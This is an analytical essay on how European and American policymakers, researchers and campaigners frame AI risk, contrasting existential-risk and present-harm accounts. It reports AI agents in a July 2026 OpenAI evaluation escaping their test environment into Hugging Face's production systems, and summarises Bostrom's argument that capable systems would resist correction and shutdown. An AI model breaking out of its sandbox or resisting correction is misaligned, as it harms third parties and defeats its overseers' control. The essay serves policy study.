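# How European and American policymakers, companies and researchers frame the risks of AI

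## The two framings and the communities compared

The people who build, study and regulate AI disagree about which of its harms deserve attention first. Some regard human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over AI, as the main danger. Others point to discrimination, surveillance, fraud and faked sexual images, which already harm people. A government worried about extinction will want to watch the few companies that train the most capable models, while one worried about discrimination will want to inspect the software that employers, banks and police forces use to make decisions.

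People often describe Europeans as concerned about AI's effects on rights and Americans as concerned about catastrophe. Whether this is accurate is an open question, and it is hard to answer partly because people use the same words differently. An official in Brussels and an engineer in San Francisco may both talk about "safety" and mean different things.

### What a framing is

In *Framing*, a work of communication research, Entman (1993) defines framing an issue as picking out certain parts of reality as one sees it and giving them more prominence than the rest. With a frame, a speaker can define a problem, diagnose its cause, morally judge whoever caused it and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, American journalists covering foreign affairs during the cold war presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and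 endorsed American support for the other side.

To show how much wording can matter, Entman retold an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent, but by only 22 per cent when Kahneman and Tversky described it as one under which 400 people would die.

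Entman notes that a text need not perform all four functions. A speaker may name a danger of AI without saying who is responsible for it, and that omission can guide an audience as much as anything the speaker includes. Entman also cautions that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it will influence readers, who bring their own beliefs to it. A count of speeches that mention extinction is therefore much weaker evidence of how voters see AI than of how politicians present it.

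### The two framings side by side

The existential-risk framing is the account on which the main danger of AI is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The present-harm framing is the account on which the main danger is harm that AI systems are already doing to identifiable people. In their typical forms the two differ on each of Entman's functions:

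| Function | Existential-risk framing | Present-harm framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Humanity may die out or lose control of AI for good | AI systems discriminate against people, spy on them, defraud them or exploit their labour |
| Cause | Systems more capable than people pursue goals that nobody intended, while developers race ahead | Companies and public bodies deploy faulty or intrusive systems in unequal societies |
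| Moral judgement | Developers are gambling with everyone's survival | Those who profit leave the costs to people with little power |
| Remedy | International limits or a halt, tests for dangerous capabilities, research on controlling AI | Bans on harmful uses, audits, enforceable rights, compensation, a say for the people affected |

Real texts closely match both columns. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared texts that set out the programmes of rival camps. For existential risk, they chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how advanced AI could escape human control. *The Problem* argues that an AI cleverer than people would disempower or wipe out humanity, whether on purpose or as a side effect. It accuses AI laboratories of not taking this seriously and calls for an international arrangement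 that can halt development. For present harms, they chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Its members want technology to serve marginalised communities, and they defend the right to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also read the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen, an American investor who accepts neither framing and sees the danger in stagnation and regulation. "Accelerationists" like him think both sides exaggerate the risks. The comparison uses only one text per camp, and manifestos put things more sharply than most members of a movement would. Still, all three texts have American origins, which makes it hard to divide the framings by continent.

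The boundary of the existential-risk framing is less sharp than its name suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) quotes definitions from two philosophers. Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and Toby Ord defines it as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include extinction, but also a society that collapses beyond recovery or becomes a lasting dystopia. A surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if its software did exactly what its owners wanted.

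The table also combines contrasts of time, scale and agency, which need not go together. A harm may have happened already or may lie ahead. It may affect one woman, an ethnic minority or everybody. It may arise because a person misuses a system that works as designed, or because the system acts in ways that nobody asked for.

### What "safety" means, and how it differs from its neighbours

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is a regulation that bans certain AI practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems (those in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or policing, or those that serve as a safety part of a regulated product). It also places duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. For the most capable of these models, it adds duties concerning "systemic risk", meaning large-scale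 risk that comes from those models. The Act's stated aims are a working single market, wider use of AI, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

"Safety" comes between health and fundamental rights in that list, a position that reflects older law on toys, machines and lifts. *Safe product*, a glossary entry by the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the definition in the EU's general product safety regulation of 2023. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. The test applies to a particular product in ordinary use.

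EU legislators tied AI even more firmly to this meaning in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI component counts as a "safety component" if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI system that stops a press before it crushes a worker's hand would fit the definition, but one that only makes the press more convenient to operate would not, unless its malfunction could hurt someone. The Act covers discrimination separately, under fundamental rights, so a European lawyer can regard a biased hiring tool as a serious legal problem without calling it unsafe.

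American usage is less settled. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) contrasts two American documents. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) had "safe and effective systems" as its first principle and included discrimination and bias among the harms that independent audits should catch. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed later in 2024, dealt mainly with AI models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either document without satisfying the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, since revoked, covered civil rights, disruption to jobs and biological weapons.

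Wang explains this flexibility with the sociological term "boundary object", which means something that different communities can use together because each gives it its own meaning. The flexibility makes coalitions possible, but it also lets two groups support the same safety law and discover only afterwards that they wanted different things from it.

Among researchers, "AI safety" more often refers to catastrophic risk. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the safety community has concentrated on long-term existential risk and on technical guarantees that systems are robust and aligned with human intentions, while the ethics community has concentrated on fairness, accountability, transparency and immediate social effects. "AI ethics" in this sense is a research field, and most of what the present-harm framing draws on comes from it.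 In the ordinary sense of the word, ethics also covers questions raised by the prospect of human extinction.

An attempt to count the two fields shows how much depends on such definitions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a critique of the safety field for neglecting racism, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The model labelled a paper as safety if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and as ethics if it was mainly about harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Only 11 per cent of them mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78 per cent of ethics papers. Some of that gap follows from the sorting rule, because each paper could have only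 one label and a safety paper about discrimination would tend to be labelled ethics. But the rule cannot explain the whole gap, because a paper mainly about misuse could mention the people harmed and still be labelled safety.

"Trustworthy AI" is the European umbrella term. The recitals of the AI Act refer to the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The term covers both physical safety and non-discrimination and gives neither priority, so it is useful to officials who do not want to choose between them.

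"Security" usually refers to protection against an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions despite uncertainty, when nobody is attacking it. By this definition, a chatbot has a safety fault if it invents a dangerous dosage, and a security fault if it gives that dosage because a hacker has tampered with it. In politics, "security" can also mean national security. Wang observes that American export controls on advanced chips, which were mostly about competition with China, also became a safety measure once people began to describe AI as the object of a new cold war.

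### Three cases

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a clear example of a present harm. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay their childcare benefits in full. For part of that time, officials used a self-learning risk model to choose which claims to examine, and a foreign nationality could raise a claimant's score. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

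The harm has already happened, its victims are known and a public body caused it, so all four of Entman's functions are easy to fill in, including the remedy, which is compensation. The software was only part of the cause. The model selected the files, but officials made the ruinous demands for repayment by applying a harsh all-or-nothing reading of the benefit rules. Advances in controlling superhuman machines would not have helped these parents, because the problem lay in an institution and its use of a tool, which is where the present-harm framing usually locates it.

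Sexual deepfakes also injure identifiable people now. Unlike in the Dutch case, the immediate wrongdoer is often a private person who misuses a system. Deepfakes also show how a rule written for one framing can miss the concerns of the other. Rules for frontier models, the most capable general models, typically apply above some level of capability and address disasters. A "nudification" app can run on a modest model, and each picture harms one person, so even thousands of pictures may never amount to the kind of event these rules cover. The safety policies that leading developers publish have a similar gap. According to Silva, they converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most, except Nvidia's and Cohere's, have no trigger for discriminatory harm.

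The EU took a different route with its July 2026 amendment, which bans AI systems whose purpose is to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that reasonable safeguards do not prevent. The ban applies regardless of the model's size. In the recitals, legislators describe such systems as a severe risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the European distinction between safety and rights is less clear than the list in the AI Act suggests.

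During Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris applied the language of existential risk to deepfakes. She spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang reads the remark as a challenge to the summit's focus on existential risk and as a question about whose safety was at stake. Bostrom and Ord reserve the word "existential" for risks to humanity as a whole, so the threat Harris described does not meet their technical definition. Her point was that this definition should not decide what governments attend to.

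The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, is the hardest of the three to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in a cybersecurity evaluation when they got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. This was a present harm because it had already happened to a specific company, and from Hugging Face's point of view it was an ordinary security breach. Yet commentators treated it as evidence about loss of control, and they had some reason to, because OpenAI had not told its agents to attack anyone.

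Fortunato (2026) gives one such reading in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, a commentary in the magazine *Social Europe*. In his view the agents needed no hostile intentions; they pursued the rewards set by their training. He expects people to lose control gradually, handing over one task after another for sensible reasons until they can no longer direct everything they formally have authority over. He traces the problem to the companies and governments that reward speed and autonomy, an argument about incentives and power that many critics of present-day AI would recognise. He also doubts that liability law, which depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, can cope with thousands of small interactions between agents.

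Fortunato's essay offers an interpretation of the break-in but no new facts about it, and a single incident cannot show that humanity is on the way to losing control for good. The break-in does make it harder to sort the two framings by date, as people usually do. Two people can agree that it happened in July 2026 and was serious, but still disagree about what caused it and whether it is evidence of corporate negligence or an early instance of something worse.

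### Who is compared, and what to keep apart

Several groups take part in this debate. In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, adopt them. In the United States, the federal government and the states need separate treatment because states such as New York have passed their own laws on frontier models, in which "catastrophic risk" means mass casualties or very large damage. Britain is in Europe but outside the EU. France has to apply the AI Act and also wants its own AI industry.

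The communities outside government are companies, researchers and campaign groups. Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general models. A much larger number of firms only use or adapt such models. Researchers and campaign groups each include supporters of both framings.

A person can hold both framings at once. When *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, about warnings of bias in language models, he replied that he considered being replaced by cleverer machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva quotes this reply as an example of misplaced priorities. Taken literally, it ranks the two threats, so Hinton may think both are real.

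Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen go further and connect the two framings. They use Ord's notion of a "risk factor", something that would not itself end humanity's prospects but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens the ability to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers. They argue that existing AI can also be a risk factor, even without superhuman abilities. Surveillance tools strengthen states against their citizens, and rivalry over AI discourages countries from cooperating and tempts them to take fewer precautions. The paper describes plausible causal paths without estimating their likelihood, so it shows that the framings are compatible but leaves open how often present harms raise existential risk. Bucknall was at Uppsala University and did the work as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, so concern about existential risk is not exclusively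 American.

Open hostility between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is easy to find on social media but seems to be rare in their papers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field. The model found no substantive engagement in 95.4 per cent of them. Of the remaining 163 papers, 32 tried to discredit the other side, 59 tried to find common ground, and the rest acknowledged the other field but kept to their own approach. The scores depend on the model's judgement, and some technical papers may not mention the other field only because the subject did not come up. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share concerns, including opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. They warn against caricatures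 on both sides, such as the belief that everyone in AI safety cares chiefly about the far future or that everyone in AI ethics denies that the technology works.

Comparing regions is also difficult because a speaker's region tends to go with a particular profession and interest. If a lawyer at the European Commission talks about discrimination and an engineer at a Californian laboratory talks about loss of control, the contrast could equally reflect their regions, their legal and technical training, or what a regulator and a company each stand to gain. Professional habits are strong. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements of models, a method better suited to studying what a system can do than what happened to the people it was used on. Money also plays a part, though *Measuring the Machine* (2026) rejects as simplistic the idea that financial interest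 and competition alone drive the divide between the two research communities.

Some speakers have more than one region or employer. Kasirzadeh, for instance, lists affiliations with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and Google DeepMind in London. A study that sorted authors by country would have to count her in two countries, and one that sorted them by interest would have to count her as both an academic and a company researcher.

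A fair test of the regional hypothesis would compare similar groups across regions, for example European lawyers with American lawyers and European companies with American companies. Two studies reviewed by Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest what such a test might show. Bakiner (2023) read 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act and found that different groups of stakeholders framed their concerns in distinct and often conflicting ways. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) read government documents on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their plans differed along cultural, political and economic lines. The plans of France and Germany, two EU members, differed from each other as well as from those of the United States.

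## Where the framings came from among researchers and campaign groups

### Oxford, the Bay Area and the open letters of 2023

The worry that people could lose control of machines is older than the communities that now argue about it. Wang traces it to a 1960 essay by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance "comes nearer and nearer" as machines grow more capable. Five years later the British statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer one, and that this process would soon produce machines far cleverer than people.

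The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to turn human extinction into an academic subject. In a 2002 article he classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly each person suffers, with existential risks highest on both scales. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain, he also argued that such a risk deserves attention even when it is improbable, because the expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, on average, 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If a trillion people might otherwise be born in future, it saves a million more. Much of the later dispute is about whether the number that includes future people should influence political decisions at all.

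Bostrom got an institute at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, in 2005. According to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of him, the technology writer James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, and a small portion of it funded the institute. The institute's early research was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* lists an EU-funded project on cognitive enhancement among the institute's main early concerns. One of its workshops brought in Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

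Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the argument that he and Yudkowsky shared. The argument starts from the premise that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system need not have goals that people would recognise as good. Staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing its goal will usually help such a system, whatever that goal is. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to resist correction even if it was not hostile to anyone. The argument's weak point is the step from abstract agents to real products, because it cannot show on its own that developers will build this dangerous kind of system.

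Stuart Russell, a British-born computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the concern more weight among engineers. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that the problem comes from the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, since whoever writes the objective will leave something out. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. A year later Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century at one in ten. This figure is his own judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

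In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe how these ideas merged with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. People entered the resulting community through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Much of this happened online, so living in Europe was not a major obstacle to joining.

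The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the campaign group that made the framing front-page news, began in the Boston area in 2014 with founders from both continents. They included Max Tegmark, a Swedish-American physicist, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that more than 30,000 people signed. Russell and Elon Musk signed in the United States and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, in Canada. European signatories included Tallinn and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge. The letter also raised propaganda and the loss of jobs, so it was broader than its reputation.

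In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a much narrower statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in California, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London. The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted it to be widely known how many experts shared that concern. In Entman's terms, the statement defines a problem but includes no cause or blame, and its only remedy is to make the problem a priority. These omissions help to explain how the heads of the laboratories could sign beside people who wanted to restrain them.

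### Courtrooms, faces and parrots

The studies that established the present-harm framing were largely American. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of the black defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent had been rated higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of the white defendants who did not reoffend.

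Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for either group. Both claims could be true. Suppose 50 out of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 out of 100 in another, and that in both groups a program flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, or 40 per cent. In the second it wrongly flags 8 out of 80, or 10 per cent. Researchers soon proved that, apart from special cases, no imperfect predictor can satisfy both notions of fairness when the underlying rates differ. Better engineering could reduce the errors, but somebody still had to decide which errors mattered more, and this is one reason the field has paid so much attention to who makes such decisions.

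In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that classified a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not have shown.

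Gebru later worked at Google, where she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four researchers called language models parrots because, they argued, the models stitch words together by statistical pattern without understanding meaning. They objected to the energy that ever larger models consume and to training data that contains many prejudiced views and is too vast for anyone to document. They also worried that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper; she said the company had fired her, and the company said it had accepted her resignation. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose research philosophy Oldenburg and Papyshev chose to represent the present-harm camp.

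FLI's March 2023 letter cited this paper in support of its warnings, and the paper's four authors responded within days. They agreed with some of the proposals, including labelling synthetic media, but rejected the reasoning. They said the letter's drafters had ignored harms that companies were already causing: worker exploitation, data taken on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed the letter's hypothetical risks to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be a leading moral priority. They called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do. Bristow and colleagues found that other critics also thought the letter gave speculative risks too much attention.

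The two sides disagreed partly about human control of AI. FLI's supporters feared that people might lose control, while Gebru and her co-authors insisted that people, mainly executives, had control and were making bad choices. Gebru and her co-authors were also unwilling to accept a six-month pause as a substitute for rules on existing products.

European campaigners came to similar concerns in a different way. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of civil-liberties groups, began in 2002, when its members were mostly fighting state surveillance and the retention of telephone and internet records. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation founded in 2016, investigates how companies and public bodies use automated decisions. These groups tend to write about rights, whereas the American studies counted errors. For example, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening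 of the AI Act* (2025) defended the AI Act as a law that bans some kinds of AI because of the risks to fundamental and consumer rights.

These histories fit the common picture of the two regions poorly, because neither framing began in only one of them. A Swede at Oxford, working partly on European money, gave existential risk its academic form, and the best-known early evidence of present harm came from Florida and Massachusetts. Where a framing began does not determine who uses it today, and much of the existential-risk community's money and many of its potential employers were soon in California.

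### What the extreme-risk groups asked of the AI Act

The organisations behind the 2023 alarm had already been active in Brussels for some time, using arguments that sound quite different from the open letters. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. It set strict rules for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters, which left it unclear how to treat a model that customers could use for either. Risto Uuk writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that FLI and others pointed out this gap in the public consultation in August 2021. Uuk is FLI's head of European policy, so he has an interest in this version of events, but documents from the period support him.

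Existential risk researchers at Cambridge, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, responded to the same consultation. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) welcomed the draft and asked for broader powers to add new systems to the high-risk list, so that the list would keep up with the technology.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made its most detailed early request in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which does not mention extinction. FLI's staff reasoned that hundreds of products may be built on one general-purpose model, so a single flaw can reach all of them. Their example was a model biased against Muslims, whose bias could spread into news articles, teaching materials and chatbots before the small companies using the model noticed. They added that European firms would be building on mostly American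 systems whose risks the firms could not fully understand. They wanted the original developers to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to assess foreseeable misuse, and to submit to an outside inspection before selling a system in Europe.

In their commentary *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) complained that the draft law placed all responsibility for the safety of such systems on their users. Kris Shrishak was a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against surveillance. The commentary's opening example was a language model from Meta that, the company admitted, readily produced toxic language and stereotypes.

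American critics of AI's present harms then asked for much the same thing. In April 2023, a few weeks after the quarrel over the pause letter, Gebru and the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre, led a policy brief with more than 50 signatories. They argued that the EU had to regulate general-purpose AI during development as well as in use, because buyers could not fix every problem that arose during development. They also wanted to stop developers from using a standard legal disclaimer to escape responsibility. They were warier of testing than FLI, warning that narrow evaluations could become a box-ticking exercise.

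By July 2023 FLI's requests had grown. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *AI Act Trilogue*, asked for "know your customer" checks like those in banking. A developer would have to find out how its business customers intended to use a model, keep checking, and cut off access if necessary. They also called for a new EU agency, an AI Office, to coordinate enforcement. In adjoining sentences they warned of discrimination against disadvantaged communities and of cheap chemical, biological and cyber weapons. They asked legislators to cover systems that can act and plan as well as chatbots.

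German organisations were working on general-purpose AI at the same time. In Berlin, Maham and Küspert (2023) mapped nine risks in *Governing General Purpose AI*. They began with unreliability because, they said, nobody can yet ensure that such models behave as intended. AlgorithmWatch held a workshop with academics that month and collected the resulting recommendations in *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023).

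FLI's papers may reflect sincere concern about bias and product safety, or its staff may have chosen the arguments most likely to persuade European legislators and held back their deeper worry. The texts don't show which, and both may be true. FLI wrote about losing control of civilisation in an open letter to the world, but about foreseeable misuse in a submission to Brussels. Audience can therefore shape framing as much as nationality does, and comparing only EU submissions with Californian manifestos will overstate the difference between the regions.

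Academics and campaigners have continued to cooperate since the Act became law. Researchers and civil-society representatives wrote to the Commission asking it to fully use its powers over the most capable models. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director signed, the other signatories include Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament.

### European objections to talk of human-level AI

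AlgorithmWatch set out its view of the existential-risk framing in a September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously. They object to the outsized attention that politicians and donors give to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a hypothetical system with the general cognitive abilities of a person, and to superintelligence, which would exceed those abilities.

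They begin with technological determinism, arguing that people who treat AGI as inevitable turn a guess about the future into a premise that every other policy has to follow from. Citizens then discuss how to align a superintelligence with human values instead of asking whether anyone should build it, who should, and under what constraints.

They also object to false precision. Anyone can check a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing it repeatedly, but researchers who poll AI scientists about the arrival of human-level AI are collecting personal opinions about something that has never happened. When those opinions are used in Bostrom's calculation, which assumes a nearly limitless future population, even a one per cent chance of catastrophe outweighs anything that affects only people alive today. Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours dangers with short causal chains.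 Violations of human rights, for example, might erode democracy, which might make countries unable to cooperate and so leave them helpless against an existential threat. Longtermists pay this route far less attention than a misaligned AI, though Loi and colleagues consider the two about equally plausible. They concede that showing how common such a bias is would take empirical research.

Finally, Loi and colleagues deny that the calculation is neutral. It has no good way to represent dignity or justice, even though a policy against extinction looks impartial because everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. In a rights-based ethics, a government may not violate one person's basic rights to benefit many others. They conclude that the two agendas could in principle inform each other, but not while one is built to override the other. Instead, they propose assessing how AI affects fundamental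 rights, investigating particular harms, and letting the affected people take part in decisions.

The criticism is strong against anyone who relies on trillions of future lives, but many people who fear AI don't rely on them. If Ord's one-in-ten estimate were roughly right, it would alarm someone who cared only about people living now and their children. The estimate is a guess, as Loi and colleagues would answer, but governments have to guess about unprecedented events, since spending nothing on a danger also implies a view of how likely it is. Loi and colleagues make a better point about what these guesses leave out, and it is closer to what some existential-risk researchers think than the paper's tone suggests.

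Two months later the dispute reached Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. At a budget conference on 20 May 2025, she had recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said in the speech, which EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reposted. She was complaining that 90 per cent of the budget is allocated in advance, and she mentioned AI to show why nobody can plan so far ahead, not to warn of extinction.

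The Irish Council for Civil Liberties used a freedom of information request to ask what the claim was based on. The Commission pointed to statements by the chief executives of Anthropic, the chip maker Nvidia and OpenAI (Combs, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, 2025). In November, 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America wrote to von der Leyen (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They regarded the executives' statements as marketing, "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". They asked her to retract the claim, examine such marketing carefully and seek impartial evidence.

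RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only observing that progress was outpacing older forecasts. This does not quite answer the complaint, because "we expect" announces a forecast, even though "approach human reasoning" is a weaker claim than "human-level AI". Von der Leyen had not said what she meant by human reasoning, so later progress could confirm or refute her depending on the test used. The objection to her sources stands either way, because a public authority ought to check sellers' forecasts about their own product with someone else before repeating them, even if the sellers may be right.

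The organisers of the letter had concerns beyond one sentence. A week later, when more than 200 people had signed, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, connected that sentence to the Commission's plans to triple Europe's data-centre capacity. They noted that data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Shrishak had written with FLI's Uuk, an extreme-risk campaigner, in 2022. He agreed with Uuk that developers should bear responsibility for their models, but he thought talk of superintelligence was bad science.

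### Attempts to join the two agendas

The most developed link between the agendas is Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument that existing AI can be an existential "risk factor". Loi and colleagues accuse longtermists of neglecting the long causal chain from damaged rights to failed cooperation, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had published an argument of this kind three years earlier.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also cite the Australian government's proposal in February 2021 to make Facebook and Google pay for the news they distributed. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search service before the parties reached an agreement. If companies can put this much pressure on a national government over news, governments may struggle to impose safety rules on them when more is at stake. Both a campaigner against corporate power and a researcher worried about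 extinction could draw on the episode. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen classify such cases using a distinction from AI governance research between accidents, deliberate misuse and "structural" risks, in which a system changes its surroundings in harmful ways. Both camps can easily overlook structural risks because they can arise without a malfunction or malicious intent.

The argument has limits as a way to reconcile people concerned about present harms with those concerned about extinction. Someone who accepts it might care about present harms only because they contribute to the risk of extinction, but a wrongly accused parent or defendant has a claim to redress whether or not humanity's future is at stake. Some harms would also get no attention, because it is hard to see how a face-analysis program that misjudges women's photographs threatens human survival.

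Bristow and colleagues look instead at how people come to be in camps. They borrow the term "ideological sorting" from political science, where it describes opinions bundling together until one of a person's views is enough to guess the others. People with unexpected combinations of views can vouch for one group to the other, but when sorting is strong, these "surprising validators" disappear and people rely on stereotypes. Vocabulary contributes to sorting. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it singles out, and calling present harms "short term" may suggest that those who study them are short-sighted.

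They acknowledge that the two camps differ. The deepest disagreement, they say, is over how likely AI is to escape control, which one camp expects to happen eventually and the other considers negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values differ too, with one side trying to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and the other putting the worst-off first. Yet members of both camps distrust companies' promises and support many of the same policies. The essay relies on what people have written and includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how far people have sorted into camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that most papers in each field do not engage with the other field, which suggests that ignorance may be a bigger obstacle than hostility.

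Some people from the two sides do work together. Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the extinction statement, helped to draft *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio and colleagues). So did Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a co-founder of AlgorithmWatch, and Abeba Birhane, who helped to lead the protest against von der Leyen's claim. The group asks governments to make AI serve the common good and to protect a right to live free from AI intrusion. Such general wording made agreement easier, but a regulator with a fixed budget could not use it to decide what to inspect first.

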